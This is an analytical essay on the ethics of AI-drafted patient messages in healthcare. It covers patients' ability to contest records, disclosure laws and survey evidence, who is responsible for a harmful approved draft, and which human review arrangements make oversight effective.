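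Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, describe a similar case involving NarxCare, a system used in the United States to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. A hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue similar to the womb lining grows outside the womb, because her score was high. Her pet's medicine had ended up in her record and raised the score. A doctor made the final decision, but the woman had no chance to explain the mistake.

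The NarxCare paper concludes that a clinician's power to overrule a system is not enough for meaningful human control, because the system must also respond to what patients know and care about. The case doesn't show that AI scribes cause the same harm, since NarxCare is a risk score that doctors face legal pressure to follow. But the argument applies to any record that a patient can't challenge. Even if a clinician checks a summary against her own memory of the conversation, only the patient knows what he meant.

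Patients could check an intake summary before it is sent. For AI scribes, Ursin and Salloch propose a "contestability window", a period before the system deletes the recording or transcript when patients and clinicians can compare it with the note. They would require the patient's consent to this storage, because stored conversations can leak, vendors may want to use them to train products, and lawyers could use any mismatch with the note.

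A right to correct the record will not help everyone. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that people whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in what they know, or hold back because they don't expect anyone to listen. A patient may also say less because a scribe is recording. A general invitation to report mistakes would therefore reach confident patients most easily, so a direct question might help more of the others speak up. Before the man leaves, the doctor could read him the line about his tablets and ask, "Is that how you've actually been taking them?"

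## What patients should be told about AI's part in a message

Patients can correct mistakes in an AI draft, but they have less reason to look for them if they think their doctor wrote it. The message to the man with the cough does not include a notice that an LLM drafted it. Many ethicists think he should know, but the philosopher Joshua Hatherley doubts that clinicians have a general duty to tell patients about their use of AI. California does not require a notice if a clinician has reviewed the message.

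### Reasons to tell patients

One reason to tell patients about AI's part in a message is respect for autonomy, the patient's ability to make their own choices. US law requires physicians to disclose information that is "material" to a treatment decision. Some states judge this by what a reasonable physician would disclose and others by what a reasonable patient would want to know, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. A patient deciding whether to stop a blood pressure drug might reasonably want to know whether their doctor worked out the advice or only approved it. Autonomy is a much weaker reason to disclose AI's part in a message about the laboratory's opening hours.

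Patients also need to judge how far to rely on a message. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that patients who know AI contributed to a scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. When AI drafts a reply, the patient may even know the missing fact. The man remembers telling the nurse about his cold. If he thinks his doctor wrote the reply, he will probably assume she took the cold into account. Knowing that software drafted it from selected parts of his record would give him a reason to mention the cold again.

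The remaining reason is honesty. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* argues that clinicians should answer questions about AI truthfully, but points out that a patient may never think to ask. Saying nothing can then leave him with a false belief. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) report a survey experiment at Duke University's health system. They found no significant difference between ratings of replies labelled as the doctor's and ratings of unlabelled replies, and suggest that patients assume a human author unless told otherwise.

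Doctors have long sent letters based on templates, and few people call that dishonest. But a clinic can agree on a template's wording in advance, whereas an AI draft makes new claims about one patient that no clinician has considered until the doctor reads them. A patient may also take several sentences of sympathy as a sign that his doctor gave him a lot of attention, even if she spent ten seconds on the message.

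### Hatherley's case against a general duty

Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, asks whether a clinician is wrong to stay silent about using AI, a narrower question than whether telling patients would be wise. He discusses systems that give clinicians information or recommendations and rejects four arguments for a duty to disclose.

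He answers the argument from risk by saying that hospitals should not use a system that is too unreliable, whatever they tell patients. If the remaining risks are small, he argues, they don't need a special warning, since doctors don't warn patients about their own unconscious biases either.

Another argument appeals to a right to refuse AI, which Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend on the ground that patients may have rational concerns about how medical AI will change society. Hatherley replies that patients would then have a right to refuse anything in healthcare that they had rational concerns about, and that hospitals might have to keep separate equipment without AI for those who refused.

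Some ethicists call information material if it would lead many patients to change their decisions. Hatherley objects that in a homophobic society this test would oblige gay doctors to reveal their sexuality. Borrowing from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, he also compares an AI recommendation to the other things that shape a doctor's opinion but that she doesn't list for patients, such as a half-remembered lecture or her last 30 patients.

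On autonomy, Hatherley accepts that a system can have values built in, such as favouring a longer life over a more comfortable one. But so can a textbook, and the doctor can still discuss the options with her patient. If she can't explain an opaque system's output, admitting that she used the system won't help her do so.

His larger worry is that disclosure could protect hospitals and developers more than patients. A hospital could use a poor system, tell everyone about it and claim to have done its duty. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, agree that a patient's consent cannot make up for missing evidence that a tool is safe and effective. They would ask for consent where a patient has a real choice, such as whether to talk to a mental health chatbot before booking therapy. An automated sepsis alert is different, because patients and clinicians usually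 cannot opt out of it.

### How far the case applies to messages

The point about safety is sound, but a hospital can both test a tool properly and tell patients about it. Pharmacies hand out leaflets with approved drugs, and the leaflet would not excuse selling a dangerous drug.

Cohen's comparison is weaker for drafted messages than for the systems Hatherley has in mind. A half-remembered lecture may influence what a doctor thinks, but she still has to write the reply, whereas she can send a draft without having formed a view. The example of the gay doctor also differs importantly, because a doctor's sexuality has no bearing on whether her advice is right, while the way a message was produced affects what it may have left out.

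Patients can have a right to know about AI in their care without having a right to refuse it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at a US hospital network and interviews with 20 of them. On a five-point scale, they agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about AI in their care (4.48) but were close to neutral on whether patients should be able to opt out (3.33). The group was small, highly educated and almost entirely white, so these averages may not hold for other patients. In any case, refusal is easy to accommodate for messages, since a doctor can always start from a blank reply.

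*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* similarly denies that patients have an unrestricted right to choose a clinician's thinking aids. But it recommends telling them whether an LLM is involved, what it does, whether their information leaves the institution, how much a human reviews and what remains uncertain. *Data over dialogue* (2025), apparently Hatherley's own thesis, even defends a duty to disclose AI used for treatment recommendations, partly because not disclosing it could interfere with patients' choices.

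None of this requires a notice for every use of AI. Bioethics Today's *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier. A label on each bottle would be pointless, and with so many notices, patients might stop reading the ones that matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* suggests a sensible boundary. Patients may not need an individual notice when AI corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved, but they should be told about a chatbot or an AI estimate of their own risk. An AI-drafted answer about the cause of a man's cough is much closer to the risk estimate than to the grammar correction.

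### What patients say they want

A democracy could require notices simply because most people want them, even if Hatherley were right about the moral arguments. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026, Pew Research Center) reports that 72% of US adults think it is extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them about using AI in their care. The question covers every use of AI, from scans to messages.

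TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* describes interviews with 40 patients at an academic medical centre. Most wanted to know when AI had drafted a message, and nearly all insisted that a clinician review it first. They had no clear preference about the wording or timing of a notice. Many saw clinicians as busy and thought AI drafts could get them an answer sooner. They didn't mind a clerical tone in a reply about a refill, but many expected more care in messages about worrying test results. Some wanted the clinician to write those messages without AI or speak to them in person.

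The survey of 1,185 patients asked people to choose between a faster AI reply and a slower one from a clinician. TechTarget gives the results by type of message:

| Type of message | What patients preferred |
|---|---|
| Scheduling or prescription refills | 57.4% preferred the faster AI reply |
| General nonmedical or administrative questions | 50.6% preferred the faster AI reply |
| New symptoms or treatment questions | 63.1% would wait for a clinician |
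| Mental health support | 63.9% wanted to hear directly from a therapist |

Even for scheduling and refills, more than two in five did not choose the AI reply. On mental health, 50.2% were comfortable with AI messages that a therapist had reviewed, and 44.3% with AI alone. This small difference, about six percentage points, suggests that many patients don't see a reviewed message as equivalent to one from the therapist.

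Administrative and clinical messages can also be hard to tell apart. A request for more lisinopril looks like an ordinary refill, but if the man mentions his cough in the same message, the reply has to address a possible side effect. A hospital deciding which messages need a notice should therefore go by the content of the reply, not the category the patient chose in the portal.

### What an AI label does to a message

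The Duke experiment tested how patients react to a label saying whether AI or a human wrote a message. In late 2023, 1,455 members of the health system's patient advisory committee answered surveys about three invented exchanges, which concerned a refill request, a question about a side effect, and a scan that showed possible cancer. Physicians wrote one set of replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote another, which physicians checked for accuracy but changed little. The researchers then randomly labelled each reply as written by AI or by a human, or gave it no label, so some labels were false.

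Participants rated the AI's text higher than the physicians', by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale and 0.43 points for how cared for they felt. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 points compared with no label. Among participants, 78% were satisfied with replies labelled as written by AI and 82% with replies labelled as written by a human.

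The penalty did not detectably depend on who wrote the reply or how serious the topic was. If the effects add up, a correctly labeled AI reply would still score about 0.17 points higher than a correctly labeled physician's reply. Hospitals that fear patients will dislike a notice therefore risk little by including one, at least in satisfaction. However, the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, so shorter drafts might lose some of this advantage.

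Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients do not have automation bias, because they preferred messages they believed came from their clinician. The experiment can't show this because it measured satisfaction with replies that physicians had checked. A test of automation bias would need to include wrong replies and measure whether people followed them.

Other experiments have found a similar penalty. Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde reported in 2024 that people rated identical medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved, even if they believed a physician had been involved too. This is some evidence against Hatherley's claim that nobody has shown an aversion to clinicians who use AI. In a study outside medicine, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did,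 but that labeling replies as AI-written weakened the effect.

### Wanting to know, and liking the message less

Patients ask to be told about AI's part in a message, then rate the message lower when it has a notice. This is consistent, because people often want to know things that make them less happy with what they have received. A satisfaction score that depends on a false belief about the author is a poor reason to keep patients uninformed. But in these experiments the label also lowered the ratings of good advice, so the lower ratings do not show that it helped patients judge the content better.

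What patients do after reading the notice matters more. Suppose harmful errors remain in 33 of 1,000 reviewed messages, as in the earlier estimate. If a notice leads a tenth of those 33 patients to query the advice, it may prevent about three harms. If it also leads one in a hundred of the other 967 to ignore sound advice, about ten people will be worse off, though perhaps less seriously. A notice that only makes readers more suspicious could therefore do more harm than good. Listing what the draft may have missed is more likely to prompt the right queries. None of these experiments measured how often a notice leads patients to query wrong advice or ignore sound advice.

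### What the law requires

California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. These messages must carry a notice that AI generated them, with instructions for reaching a human provider. The notice goes at the beginning of a letter or email and stays visible throughout an online chat. The law does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills, which roughly matches what patients say they want.

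AB 3030 also exempts any message that a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed. If the man's doctor approves her draft, the law does not require her to tell him about the AI.

Since January 2026, a second California law, AB 489, has prohibited AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed professional is providing the advice. For example, a company could not present its chatbot as "Dr. Lee, your family physician". AB 489 covers consumer chatbots, which AB 3030 covers only when a healthcare provider uses them. It probably has little effect on messages drafted by AI, because a licensed doctor sends them.

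*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an intake chatbot but probably not a draft that a doctor reads and sends, since the patient is corresponding with the doctor. Italy goes further and requires that patients be told whenever AI is used in their care. On that reading, a hospital in Rome would have to tell the patient about the draft, while one in Los Angeles could send the same reviewed message without a notice.

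Article 50 also has an exemption for human review, but it covers a different kind of text. Publishers of AI-generated text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless a human has reviewed it and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. California's exemption requires only human review.

### Does review justify silence?

There are fair reasons for California's exemption. Clinicians often rewrite most of a draft, as they did in Groningen, and a notice that AI generated the message would then be misleading. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have clinicians review drafts, because unreviewed messages must carry a notice that patients may not like.

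But the exemption works as intended only if review puts the doctor's judgement behind the advice. AB 3030 does not say how long she must spend on a draft or whether she must open the chart. The physicians in the simulated inbox missed about two thirds of the planted errors, yet their messages would presumably have qualified if they had read the drafts. The exemption can also encourage cursory review, since a quick approval is the easiest way for a hospital to avoid the notice. A patient who gets a barely reviewed message probably believes his doctor wrote it, and he lacks the warning that would have come with an unreviewed one.

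The exemption is therefore a good reason to leave "generated by AI" off a reviewed message, but not to withhold all notice of AI's part in it. A hospital could attach a different notice whenever a clinical claim from the AI draft remains in the reply. If the doctor rewrote the advice and kept only the greeting, no notice would be needed. California's law allows hospitals to add such a notice, and Duke's health system chose to introduce its own.

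### Three ways to word a notice

Duke's researchers asked participants to rank five possible notices, and 893 people replied. The second notice in this table was the most popular, with a third of them ranking it first. The first notice in the table follows AB 3030, and the third is a more specific alternative.

| Notice | What the patient may infer | When it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "AI generated this message. To reach a member of staff, call the clinic." | Perhaps no clinician judged the advice | The doctor checked the advice carefully or rewrote it |
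| "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." | Dr. T. chose the words and judged the advice | She sent the draft almost unchanged |
| "AI drafted this reply from your message and parts of your record. Dr. T. checked the advice against your chart and agrees with it." | Software chose most of the words, but Dr. T. judged the advice | She only skimmed the draft |

The popular notice is short and reassuring, but "automated tools" could mean a spellchecker, so a patient would have little reason to suspect that software had proposed the cause of his cough. Duke's team wrote the options partly to make patients feel comfortable with automation, and people may have liked this one because it gives so little detail about AI. Its popularity is a weak reason to prefer it, especially since the 40 patients interviewed had no clear favourite.

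The third notice gives the patient the most information, but it also makes a claim about what the doctor did. If the software adds it to every message, it will often be false, and it could make patients trust a skimmed draft more than they would with no notice. The doctor should have to confirm that claim herself. If she has only read the draft, the notice should say "Dr. T. read this reply before sending it", which lets the patient infer less. She should still check the chart when the advice depends on it.

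Neither version of the notice tells the man what to do with the information. An extra sentence could: "If you have told us something that this reply doesn't take into account, please write back." To test whether it helps, a hospital could show volunteers the man's story, including his call to the nurse, and then a reply that either ignores or mentions the cold. Each volunteer would see one version of the notice, with or without the extra sentence, and say who had decided that the tablets were the cause. The researchers would count how many volunteers wrote back about the cold when the reply ignored it, and how many did so needlessly when the reply had already mentioned it.

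## Who is responsible for a harmful message

Suppose the man with the cough had added a line to his Sunday message: "My lip was a bit puffy on Saturday, but it went down." Lisinopril occasionally makes the lips, tongue or throat swell, which can block the airway, so he should stop the tablets and get medical help the same day. The AI draft explains the cough and tells him to keep taking the tablets until his doctor changes them, but doesn't mention his lip. On Monday the doctor approves it after eight seconds. That night his tongue swells. He delays calling an ambulance because the message told him to keep taking the tablets, and he is left with brain damage.

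### Paying, explaining and doing wrong

If the patient's family asks who is responsible, they may mean who must pay (liability), who must explain and justify what happened (answerability), or who did wrong (blame).

Liability for damages, the duty to explain the message, and fault for the harm can fall on different people. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, so the hospital could owe damages even if its managers did nothing wrong. The doctor may have to explain the message to a medical board that then clears her. The company that sells the records software may be at fault for writing a careless prompt, but its contract may leave the hospital to pay.

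What each party should have to explain depends on what it controlled:

| Party | What it controlled | What it owes the family afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Whether to read his message closely, and whether to send the draft | An honest account of what she checked |
| Hospital | Whether to use the tool, how to test it, and how much time to allow for review | Its test results, and its reasons for thinking review would catch omissions |
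| Records software vendor | The prompt, which it kept confidential, and the choice of chart items | What the model received, and how the prompt dealt with urgent symptoms |
| Model developer | The model's training and general testing | The weaknesses it knew about, and whom it told |

The doctor had the last and simplest chance to prevent the harm, because the message on her screen mentioned the lip. But the hospital and the vendor had a warning too. When researchers in Boston tested GPT-4's replies to patients in 2024, most of the dangerous ones failed to tell the patient to seek urgent care. Anyone who introduced a drafting tool after those results should have tested it for this fault. The developer deserves less blame, since it supplied a general model and never saw the man's chart. It would deserve more if it had promoted the model for this use while concealing poor results.

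### Why the software cannot answer for the message

The tool view depends mainly on answerability. It leaves authority with the clinician because she can say why she believes the advice and what would change her mind. If the man's wife asks why nobody mentioned his lip, someone has to give her a reason, accept criticism of it and change what happens next time. An LLM will produce a reason if asked, but it generates that reason after the fact, and the reason may not describe what led to the omission. It also holds no licence that could be revoked and cannot owe the wife an apology.

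*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can bear none of a clinician's moral responsibilities. It follows the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, for whom a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. On this account, a clinician is responsible for how she applies knowledge to a particular person, for responding to that person's suffering, and for judging what should be done for him.

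Some philosophers reject tests such as free will and base moral status on relationships instead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that the relationship that matters in medicine is the face-to-face encounter, which AI cannot enter. This reply is weaker for portal messages, because the doctor doesn't meet the patient face to face either. No court or medical board can currently hold a model accountable, whether or not it is conscious, and this simpler point is enough to support the tool view.

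Clinicians are also answerable for ignoring good advice. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that if a tool has been shown to reduce errors in a task, a clinician who unjustifiably declines to use it fails in her professional responsibility. If the draft had told the man to get help that day and the doctor had deleted that sentence, she would have to explain the deletion too.

### A gap, or a crumple zone

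In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Their makers cannot fully predict what they will do and their users cannot fully control them, so it can seem unfair to hold either responsible. Omeljančiuk and colleagues see the same gap when clinicians rely on systems they cannot verify. Gitau asks whether the clinician is responsible for a recommendation she barely examined, the developer for a model whose overconfidence was foreseeable, or the institution for inadequate safeguards. Gitau considers the question unresolved in both law and philosophy.

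The gap in responsibility is smaller in this case than it first appears, because the hospital and the vendor could have predicted that some drafts would leave out urgent advice. Blame doesn't require that anyone could have predicted this particular draft, which nobody could. People blame a restaurant that never checks its fridge when a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't have predicted which customer would. The harder problem is that several parties each contributed a little, so each can blame the others.

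The doctor is the easiest person to blame for a harmful message. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human in an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

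The description partly fits. The doctor's name is on the message, and the software's log shows that she approved it in eight seconds. The log doesn't show that she had half an hour to answer 60 messages. If checking a draft properly takes two minutes, she needed two hours. The hospital created that shortage of time, but an investigator who looks only at the log will conclude that she was careless.

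However, she could have read one more line before she pressed "send". She would have a much better excuse if the man had told a nurse about his lip over the phone and the software had left the nurse's note out of the prompt without notifying her.

It also matters that many of her colleagues might have made the same mistake. In the simulated inbox, most of the physicians missed each planted error, including one in a draft that overlooked a possible blood clot. But a mistake can be common and still blameworthy, as speeding is. A better test is whether a careful doctor with enough time would have caught the omission. If so, whoever denied this doctor that time shares the blame. If even careful doctors often miss such omissions, more of the blame belongs to those who chose review as the main safeguard.

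### Trainees and laboratory results

A defender of the tool view could argue that a doctor can answer for a draft she didn't write, because medicine solved this problem long ago. Senior doctors answer for letters that trainees write, and doctors act on potassium results without repeating the test.

A supervisor can ask a trainee why he left a detail out of a message, and he may volunteer that he wasn't sure about it. Over several months she learns which cases he handles well and can adjust her checking. A qualified trainee also has professional duties, so he shares responsibility for the message, whereas a drafting tool does not. The tool's past record may also become a poor guide to how it will perform when the vendor changes the model or the prompt.

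Laboratories offer a closer comparison, because doctors rely on their results but cannot question the machine that produced them. The laboratory is responsible for the accuracy of a potassium result, while the doctor is responsible for how she acts on it and for querying it if it makes no sense. The laboratory tests its equipment on samples with known values, and it can warn doctors if it finds a batch of wrong results. This division of responsibility works because the question is narrow and the laboratory can check the answer. An AI-drafted message may contain ten claims and leave out another that it should include, and often nobody takes responsibility for its medical content before it reaches the doctor.

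Both comparisons show that people can be responsible for work they didn't do, but in both cases somebody else is responsible for part of it. Applied to AI drafts, the laboratory comparison supports giving vendors some of a laboratory's duties rather than leaving the doctor responsible for everything.

### What medical boards expect of doctors

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) says the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should be accountable for any resulting harm. The report is nonbinding, as JD Supra points out, but it indicates how the boards may approach such cases.

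The FSMB expects doctors to have a rationale for following an AI recommendation. Simply carrying it out may fall below the standard of care, regardless of the patient's outcome. On that view, the doctor who approved the draft in eight seconds might have failed in her duty even if the draft had been perfect. Even when a system is too complex to trace step by step, a doctor should be able to give a reasonable interpretation of its output and explain why acting on it met the standard of care.

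A doctor who departs from the AI's advice should record why, and the reason should generally be that following the advice would not have met the standard of care. This rule makes sense for a system that recommends treatment, but not for every drafted message. Clinicians don't use many of the drafts, and recording a reason each time could take longer than writing the reply.

FSMB also asks hospitals to teach physicians about the tools they choose, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. It wants developers to build tools that boards can audit. But the boards can discipline only the people they license. In the man's case, a board could act against the doctor but not against the hospital that gave her 30 seconds per message or the vendor that wrote the prompt. Even a fair-minded board could therefore treat her as the crumple zone.

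The American Psychological Association similarly holds that clinicians remain responsible and that AI should add to their judgement, not replace it, according to Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues (2026) in *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy*. They add that the standard of care for mental health practitioners who use AI remains largely undefined.

### What the FDA asks of the software

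The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency explains how it interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software from those rules. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
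3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

So the law does not require that clinicians be able to review the basis of every recommendation, but if they cannot, the software counts as a device and its maker may have to meet the rules for devices. FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by identifying the information it uses, describing in plain language how it was built and tested, and showing what information is missing for a particular patient. One of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails this condition because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it considered or what most influenced its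 suggestions. A drafting tool like the one in Groningen, which hid its prompt and the information it selected from the chart, would probably fail for similar reasons if the condition applied to it.

It is unclear whether the test applies. None of FDA's examples is a drafted reply to a patient, and the closest is software that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), by two FDA officials, lists administrative support and electronic patient records as separate exemptions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has previously treated some clinical documentation software as administrative, that its view of other documentation tools remains unclear, and that the guidance does not address AI.

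A draft about opening hours is administrative, but a draft that tells a man to keep taking lisinopril looks like a treatment recommendation. It might fail the third condition, because FDA doesn't count a specific treatment directive as mere support. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. That exception may not cover an ordinary cough, because changing the drug now and waiting a week may both be appropriate.

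Software that gives recommendations directly to patients also meets the definition of a device. A drafting tool could therefore fall outside the device rules because its drafts go to a doctor first, while a tool that sent the same text straight to the patient would fall under them. The exemption depends on what the software is meant to let the doctor do, regardless of how carefully she does it, so a vendor could benefit from it even if doctors typically approved drafts in eight seconds.

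FDA does take automation bias into account. It reasons that people rely more on software when they have no time to consider other information, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. It cites one 2004 conference paper for this. More recent evidence suggests that lack of time is only part of the problem, since planted errors also misled trained physicians who had far longer than a portal message usually gets. A portal tool may also receive urgent messages that nobody designed it to handle, such as the one about the man's swollen lip.

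These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI but proposed no new policy, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Lawsuits and contracts

Brenner and colleagues describe two lawsuits over other uses of AI. In *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, filed in San Diego in November 2025, a patient alleges that an AI scribe recorded clinical conversations and sent them to an outside company without proper consent. He also alleges that the notes falsely stated he had consented. In *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in May 2026, the plaintiffs allege that a person with a history of substance use was harmed after relying on a chatbot's advice. The allegations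 are unproven, and neither case concerns a flawed draft reply that a doctor approved.

Hospitals and vendors can largely agree in advance on who will pay if a message causes harm. Brenner and colleagues advise clinicians and health systems to check their contracts for limits on liability and for indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. They also advise clinicians to check whether their insurance excludes AI.

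Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the man's family $5 million, and the hospital's contract limits its claim against the vendor to $1 million. The hospital would have to pay the other $4 million, even if an inquiry found the vendor's prompt half to blame. The vendor would still owe the family an explanation of why the draft reply to a message about a swollen lip ignored the swelling, because only the vendor has seen the prompt.

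## Which oversight arrangements are ethically adequate

The doctor approved the draft about the man's swollen lip in eight seconds. Formally, she oversaw it, because she could have changed or deleted it and the software recorded her approval. Whether this was real oversight depends on what she could have noticed and done in that time.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this only if she meets four conditions:

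- She has the power to change the outcome.
- She knows enough about the case and the system to see a risk and what would avert it.
- She is in control of herself, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task.
- She intends to do the job properly, which in medicine means acting for the patient.

Lack of time mainly keeps a doctor from finding out what she needs to know. In extreme cases, it also removes her power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A "discard" button works, but a doctor with 30 seconds per message has little chance to find out when to press it.

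On this account, power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible. A hospital that gives its doctors too little time therefore weakens both the safeguard and the case for blaming the doctors when it fails. People seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on oversight of a drone that crashed, in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash.

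The way a hospital sets up the job can also undermine doctors' good intentions. If it judges doctors by how many messages they clear, careful reviewers look slow. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may leave bad output alone. The US medical boards' advice to record reasons for departing from AI carries this risk. Asking doctors for a brief reason whether they accept or reject a serious recommendation would remove the incentive to accept.

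### Control by the whole system

These conditions concern one overseer, but several people shape a message before she sees it. The idea of meaningful human control, discussed in *Meaningful human control* (2021), goes back to debates about autonomous weapons and applies to the whole arrangement of people and software. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it, which Pozzi and Santoni de Sio apply to medicine.

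The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. A hospital can test this by adding "My lip was a bit puffy on Saturday" to a message about a cough. If the reply sent to the patient stays the same, the system isn't tracking a reason that matters. The system can still pass if the draft ignores the swelling, provided the doctor reliably catches the omission.

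A system can also follow one person's reasons at the expense of others'. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal from distal tracking and notes that proximal tracking can be perfect while distal tracking fails. For example, a tool might follow a doctor's instruction to keep replies short, and so omit the emergency warning that the hospital wants every patient with a swollen lip to get.

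The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its behaviour. Drafting tools can easily fail this condition because the vendor does not know the patients and the doctor does not know the prompt. A hospital could meet it by appointing a physician who sees the prompt and the test results and has the authority to switch the tool off.

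Tracing doesn't require a clinician to approve every message. Omeljančiuk and colleagues set a stricter standard. Their five requirements include the primacy of clinical judgement and a ban on forced automation, and they want the clinician to interpret AI output for the particular patient. Someone who holds this view could accept an automatic reply about parking but would probably reject one about a cough, however well the system had performed in tests.

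### Oversight on paper

An "epistemic placebo" is a safeguard that documents oversight without providing it. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2026) introduces the term for a measure that appears to provide oversight and leaves a record of compliance, but lacks at least one of these elements:

- a reviewer who is competent in the field
- a set process with defined points of decision
- enforceable consequences for ignoring it
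- a record of what reviewers did and what resulted

The label does not apply to a hospital that has documented a gap and set a date for closing it. Auditors can look for three warning signs: no named and qualified reviewer, no record of whether the reviewer accepted, changed or rejected the output, and no real authority for the reviewer to overrule it.

The eight-second approval could pass all three checks, because the doctor was qualified, the log recorded her decision, and she was free to delete the draft. The definition should also require evidence that reviewers in this hospital catch errors in the time they actually get.

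Hospitals could collect such evidence by occasionally placing a flawed draft in the inbox and blocking it from being sent. Airport security services similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Sterz and colleagues suggest that practice with system errors can also help people recognise real ones. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the hospital learns that its safeguard is ineffective before a real error harms a patient.

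### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician approves every draft | Errors she can see in the text or remembers enough to question | Many omissions, and errors that sound plausible | Reading time for every message, including trivial ones |
| The clinician makes her own judgement, then sees the AI text | Omissions and wrong assumptions in the draft | Errors that she and the AI share | Much of the time that drafting saves |
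| Software checks the draft before the clinician does | Some omissions, mix-ups and faulty advice | Facts that are missing from the record, and unwritten local rules | False alarms |
| Low-risk messages go out without review, and staff audit a sample | Repeated faults, after the event | Rare errors, and risky messages sorted as low-risk | Harm to patients before an audit finds the fault |
| AI takes the history, and a physician decides before the patient gets advice | Gaps in the history | Facts the patient never mentions, and wrong conclusions the physician accepts | A wait for the patient and long notes for the physician |

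Requiring a clinician to approve every draft leaves her with full power but does little to keep her attentive. Reviewers check less once a system has worked well for some time, and Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that turning to other work is even rational. The missed errors in the simulated inbox are therefore weak evidence that those physicians were unusually careless. A hospital that uses this arrangement has to limit the number of drafts per doctor.

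Having the clinician judge the case before she sees the draft addresses anchoring directly. The software could first ask her to type the main points of her reply, such as "drug or cold? ask about swelling". She can then compare the draft with her own list, which makes a missing warning much easier to notice. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case before they decide seems to partly reduce anchoring, although it also makes them like the system less.

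However, an independent judgement protects her less when the AI agrees with it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others on "false confirmation", in which a clinician makes a mistake and the AI repeats it. Estimates of how often this happens range from 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Showing the system's reasons did not meaningfully help.

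### Checking drafts with software

Chen and colleagues built a checker called RAEC (Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking) for the drafts at Stanford. It gives an LLM the patient's message, the draft, information from the chart, and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. The LLM first decides whether the draft contains an error, then classifies any error using a list of 59 types. The researchers also ran the checker without the past replies and compared both versions' results with the labels of the physician who had found errors in 57 of 100 drafts.

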